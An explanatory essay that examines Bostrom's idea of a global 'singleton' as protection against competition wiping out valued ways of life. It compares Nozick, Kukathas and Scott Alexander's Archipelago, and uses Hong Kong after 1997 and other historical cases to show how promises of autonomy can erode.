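Even if everyone had a vote, a worldwide majority could choose one school curriculum, one family law or one kind of economy, leaving no place for some ways of life. Bostrom thinks a singleton could avoid this. In 2004 he wrote that it would be a monolith only in the trivial sense of having some way to solve its internal coordination problems. It could permit experiments because it could still step in later if one threatened its constitution.

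In the same paper he also argues that competition may eliminate some of the most valuable ways of life, and that if it would, only a singleton could protect them.

### Ways of life that competition could eliminate

Bostrom's examples come from a future in which human minds run on computers and can copy themselves. In one, these minds hire specialised software to do more and more of their thinking, because it is cheaper, until nobody conscious is left. In the other, they stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because anyone who stops for music or friendship falls behind. Bostrom argues that people could not prevent such an outcome just by choosing a better life for themselves, since those who chose otherwise would gradually replace them. He doesn't predict either outcome.

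Ordinary economic growth can have a similar effect. Suppose two economies start out equal. One gives more time to family, worship and rest, and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other grows by 3 per cent.

| Years | Slower economy | Faster economy | Slower economy's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| 200 | 52 | 369 | 12% |
| 300 | 380 | 7,098 | 5% |

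The slower society still produces 380 times as much as it did at the start, so it is not poor. Bostrom distinguishes between a group losing its resources until it dies out and merely holding a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He considers even the second a disaster, because the winners would use up resources, especially in space, that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares only that a way of life continues might not mind a 5 per cent share.

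But after 300 years, the faster-growing society could be dangerous even if it spent only a small share of its output on weapons, because about 5 per cent would equal its neighbour's entire output. Societies that foresee this may change before anyone attacks them. Japan kept its independence by giving up much of its old social system. After American warships arrived in 1853, its leaders saw how far the country had fallen behind. Within 25 years a new government had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and forbidden the samurai to wear swords in public.

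Bostrom proposes that a singleton change what competition rewards. It could tax activities that threaten to crowd out valued ways of life, subsidise those ways of life, and ban the most dangerous activities outright. He prefers taxes to general bans because the activities may be very productive. He also rejects trying to stop unwanted kinds of people or minds from appearing, because that might require a society where nothing could change.

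The tax might not have to be large. Suppose that two economies grow according to the resources they own, and each begins a year with 100 units. One ends the year with 102 and the other with 103, so moving half a unit from the faster to the slower would keep them equal. If those resources were worth five times a year's income, the transfer would cost the faster economy about 2.5 per cent of its income. Rich countries give well under 1 per cent of theirs in foreign aid. Bostrom thinks the policy would have to be global, because a country that taxed its own most productive firms this way would fall further behind its rivals.

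Bostrom doubts that people who value a way of life could preserve it just by paying for it themselves. More productive rivals might rob them or persuade governments to favour the rivals' interests, and their own descendants might come to want different things. Collective action is also a problem, because even if a million people all wanted music and friendship to exist in the distant future, each would know that one person's contribution made almost no difference.

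Governments have tried something like Bostrom's tax on a small scale without a singleton. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies. This gives countries with high taxes and generous public services some protection against countries that attract firms with low taxes. But a rule that protects one economic system may restrict another. Ireland had built part of its economy on a rate of 12.5 per cent, which it gave up for those companies.

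The growth example also assumes that a difference of one percentage point lasts for three centuries, but slower-growing countries often catch up by copying what works elsewhere. A community can also compete successfully without being productive if it has many children and they stay. The Amish, Christian farming communities that avoid much modern technology, have grown from a few thousand people in the United States in 1900 to about 400,000. However, a government protects their land, and without that protection they would struggle to keep it from a neighbour with an army.

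### Defence instead of coordination

Assadi's third condition is a strong and lasting advantage of defence over attack. If nobody could conquer the Amish, they would not need a government to protect them. He gives the example of the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who kept their way of life because farming peoples could not easily reach them.

Better ships ended that protection. Britain established a penal colony on the islands in 1858, and disease and violence killed most of the Great Andamanese. The people of nearby North Sentinel Island still live largely without outside contact, but they could not defend themselves against a modern army. India governs the islands and forbids anyone to approach the Sentinelese, who now depend on that stronger power's decision to leave them alone. A small society would survive under a tolerant singleton in roughly the same way.

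A defensive advantage also protects whoever is in charge. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. The output ratio is close to the one between the two economies in the table after 300 years. North Korea's political and economic system has survived, but few people would choose to live under it.

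Assadi suggests that defence might have a permanent advantage in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies beyond one another's reach. A society might compete hard until it was safe and only then start living by its own values. But it would need great patience, and centuries of competition might change its values before it could act on them.

The chance of a strong defensive advantage also lowers Assadi's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. In the earlier example, the chance of having neither a world government nor strong multilateral coordination was 56 per cent. If the chance of a strong defensive advantage in that case is 25 per cent, the bound is 0.56 × 0.75, or 42 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the bound falls to about 34 per cent.

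Assadi wants to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility, and does not defend any particular estimate. The bound would fall below 1 per cent only if each condition had a nearly 80 per cent chance of holding even if the ones before it had failed.

Competition might not decide everything even if all three conditions were absent. Assadi acknowledges that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, apparently at some economic cost, and that constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without necessarily being the most competitive. He argues that modern wealth leaves room for such choices and that technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate the less efficient ones, but both of these circumstances could end. Likewise, the three conditions would prevent an evolutionary future only if they were permanent. Even a world government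 that lasted a million years would rule for only a small part of the time that the Earth can support life.

### What everyone would have to share

A tolerant singleton would still need some rules that applied to everyone. Robert Nozick tried to keep such rules to a minimum in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that protects people from force, theft and fraud and does little else. In such a state, anyone could found a community and try to attract members. People would leave the communities they disliked, so some would empty and others would spread. Nozick thought this process of trial and error would work better than designing an ideal society in advance, because people are too complicated for anyone to plan for. People could also revive a failed arrangement if circumstances changed.

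The communities need not be libertarian themselves. Nozick allows that there might be no functioning capitalist institutions at all, in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023). One community could have private property and another could live as a kibbutz, an Israeli settlement with common ownership. Only people who want to force everyone into a single pattern would have to give up their aim. Nozick kept much of this view later in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that a society should compel people only to respect one another's rights against interference.

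Nozick's communities would still compete, but for members instead of territory. Most kibbutzim once paid everyone equally, but since the 1990s the majority have introduced unequal pay, partly to stop their most skilled members from leaving. For Nozick, a pattern that people abandon voluntarily has failed to satisfy them. Bostrom might think that something valuable had been lost that a subsidy could have saved. Nozick's state could not pay that subsidy, because he regards taxing earnings to help others as comparable to forced labour. A singleton that followed his rules would protect communities from conquest but could not use subsidies to protect them from slower forms of competition.

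The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants an even weaker authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People may leave their communities, but outsiders should not impose reforms on a community, even one that treats its members badly. He also thinks Nozick should have endorsed anarchy. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas argues that even a minimal state would have to collect taxes, which might ruin communities that produced little surplus. But without any common authority, nothing would prevent the largest community from conquering the rest.

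In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), published on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a similar archipelago with a common government, UniGov. Groups of like-minded people sail to empty islands and found communities with whatever rules they like, from strict religious law to unregulated capitalism. UniGov has an army to stop the communities from invading or polluting one another. It also prevents them from broadcasting to communities that do not want to listen.

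Alexander thinks UniGov's most important duty is to care for children, who have not chosen where they live. In his example, a girl in a conservative Christian community turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, and UniGov gives her a free ticket to another island. He says UniGov would burn down a city that tried to stop her. This is presumably a joke, but UniGov would need some way to overrule the city. UniGov also enforces strict laws on how parents treat their children, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands and how to leave.

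### Whether the common rules would stay few

Alexander says that UniGov "does very very little". But each of its duties would involve it in decisions about how communities live.

| Duty | Basic rule | What someone would also have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Keep exit open | Anyone may leave | Who must accept them, and what property they may take |
| Protect children | Every child learns about other communities | What the lessons contain, and how long children stay in school |
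| Prevent harm to outsiders | No community may damage another's climate | How much each may drive, farm and burn |
| Stop people from leaving to avoid taxes | Those who leave repay some of the benefits they received | What they received, and whether they left for a good reason |

A right to leave is of little use to people with nowhere to go, so Alexander proposes a capital that must accept anyone. In 2021 Gallup found that about 16 per cent of the world's adults, or nearly 900 million people, would like to move permanently to another country. If one in ten of them chose the capital, it would have about twice as many people as the largest city today, and UniGov would have to pay to house them.

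People may also have to leave their property behind. In the 1960s a colony of Hutterites, Christians who own everything in common, expelled several members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the colony's assets, but in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. The ruling protected common ownership but left them with almost nothing after a lifetime of work. The opposite ruling might have forced the colony to sell its land whenever enough people left. A common authority that guaranteed exit would have to favor one of these results over the other.

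Freedom to leave can also make punishment difficult, since an offender can move. Amish congregations deal with this without a central authority. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) explains, if one congregation accepts someone whom another is shunning, the second will shun all the members of the first. Someone who dislikes the rules can still change congregations, but an offender cannot easily escape punishment by doing so. However, the arrangement would also work against someone whose only offence was to criticise the elders.

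Schooling is harder still. In 1972 the US Supreme Court decided that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school after the eighth grade, when most are about 14. Justice Douglas objected that the court had not considered what the children might want. More schooling would make it easier for children to leave but might destroy the community they grew up in. Alexander would side with the child, and Kukathas would largely leave the matter to the community.

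The duty to prevent harm has the fewest natural limits. In 1942 the US Supreme Court upheld a penalty against Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than a federal quota allowed. He used much of his wheat on his own farm, but the court held that the federal power over trade between states still applied, because if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat and affect the national market. Alexander himself warns that if governments can restrict anything that does indirect harm, people will return to fighting over how everyone else should live.

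Common powers do not always keep expanding. In 1995 the same court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it had too little to do with trade between states. Swiss cantons still set many of their own taxes and run their own schools after more than 170 years of federal government. Independent courts and strong local politics can therefore slow the spread of common rules. But the courts that settle such disputes usually belong to the central government, and under a singleton no outside court could overrule them.

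Even a small set of rules would also exclude some political and economic systems. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. A state like that could not survive under a singleton that enforced a right of exit, nor could a militaristic empire survive under one that banned war. Dangerous technology could narrow the range further. If anyone could make a weapon that destroyed cities, even a remote religious settlement might have to accept cameras and inspectors, which could end its seclusion even if it kept its prayers and common kitchen.

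Secession might allow more variety, but the new countries would have to rebuild a common authority to recreate Alexander's archipelago. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, mentions California or Texas leaving the United States as a move towards the archipelago. After secession, a resident of Texas would no longer have a federal court to protect the right to leave or to limit pollution from California.

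### A world without rivals

When one country fails, others can often help to correct it. According to Bostrom, competitors may overtake or invade a failing state, its people may leave, foreign inventions may reach it, and more successful societies can inspire reform.

Hong Kong, then a British colony, gave people in mainland China a place to flee to and an example of a different economic system. In the 1960s and 1970s, large numbers of people fled there from the mainland, some by swimming across the bay at night. They could see that people with much the same language and culture were far richer under that system. In 1980 the Chinese government set up a special economic zone just across the border in Shenzhen, where it allowed foreign investment and private business. If the whole world had followed China's economic policies of 1970, reformers would have had no such example to learn from, and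 refugees would have had no other economic system to escape to.

A bad singleton might not need to keep up with new technology. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might make it safer, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that distinguishes safe changes from dangerous ones. Assadi also reports Robin Hanson's worry that a world government might slowly decay without competition, as many firms and legal systems seem to do.

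History offers little direct evidence. *Singleton*, a post on the same forum, asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France, and allows that it might have done so faster. It tentatively suggests that dictatorships are not very stable and that some improve from within, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. But the Soviet Union had rivals to keep up with. The post suggests studying isolated societies such as Japan before 1853, but acknowledges that no democracy has been large, isolated and recent.

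Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce this danger. If one region's schools or hospitals failed, people could compare them with others, move away or copy what worked elsewhere. China later extended many policies from the Shenzhen special economic zone to the rest of the country, which suggests that even an authoritarian government can learn this way.

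This would work much better for local mistakes than for mistakes in the common rules. If a singleton banned a safe and valuable technology everywhere, no region could show that the ban was unnecessary. Regions could correct the centre only if it was willing to listen or if they were strong enough to resist it. Regions that strong would be rivals, and the world would no longer be a singleton. Bostrom's safeguard is therefore unreliable in a bad singleton, where it is most needed.

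### Hong Kong after 1997

In 1984, Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration, under which Britain would hand Hong Kong back to China in 1997. China promised that the territory would keep its capitalist system and way of life for 50 years after the handover, with a high degree of autonomy in everything but defence and foreign affairs. China's Basic Law for Hong Kong put these promises into effect and gave the Standing Committee of China's national parliament the final power to interpret them.

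For many years the promise largely held. Hong Kong had independent courts and critical newspapers, and every June crowds commemorated the people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In 2003 the local government dropped a security bill after about half a million people marched against it. In 2019 a proposal to allow extradition to the mainland led to even larger protests, some of them violent. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils.

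On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee imposed a security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. It made secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces punishable by up to life in prison. The next year Beijing cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90 and required candidates to pass a loyalty check. The Chinese government argued that national security had always been its responsibility, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security law that the Basic Law required.

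An exception for security can become very broad if the central government decides what security means. A singleton would have the same exception, because by definition it must be able to defeat threats to its supremacy. Hong Kong's economic system, including its own currency, customs border and low taxes, has survived much better than its political freedoms. A singleton might likewise tolerate different economies, which could be useful to it, more readily than parties and newspapers that questioned its authority.

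China is not a singleton, so the comparison is imperfect. Its government feared that foreign governments were using the protests against it, and a singleton would have no foreign governments to fear. But people under a bad singleton would also have no independent country to move to. By contrast, Britain offered many people in Hong Kong a new visa in 2021, and more than 150,000 had used it to move to Britain by 2025.

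Some promises of autonomy have lasted. In 1921 the League of Nations decided that the Åland Islands, whose people speak Swedish, should belong to Finland but have guarantees for their language and culture. A century later the islands still have their own parliament and restrict who may buy land. Finland cannot change the law on their autonomy without that parliament's consent, whereas Beijing could reinterpret Hong Kong's Basic Law by itself. Åland is an easier case, because it has only about 30,000 people and poses no threat to Finland. Still, the comparison suggests that a region should have a veto over changes to its status, and that someone other than the central government should settle disputes about what was promised.

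Coordination without a government might seem safer because no central government could break its promises. In the discussion below *Singleton*, one commenter proposes a "non-sovereign singleton" that would deal only with threats to humanity's survival and leave countries free to differ on everything else. If one country failed to stop a dangerous project, the others would detect it and act together. The commenter's model is the medieval Catholic Church, which collected a tenth of many peasants' income across states that were often at war.

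An authority without a state can enforce uniformity if its followers are willing to use their own weapons. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a religious movement in southern France that he considered heretical. He had no large army of his own, but nobles from the north fought for him and killed thousands of people. Followers of a worldwide moral code could enforce it in the same way, and no office would have the power to exempt a dissenting community.

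Agreements among states protect the states themselves better. A country with its own army and courts does not have to rely on anyone's promise to let it keep its economic system. Regions and minorities within those countries would gain much less. The Joint Declaration was itself an agreement between independent powers, with no court to settle disputes. Britain declared that China had broken it, and China rejected the complaint. Britain could open its borders to people from Hong Kong, but it would not go to war with a nuclear power to restore their legislature.
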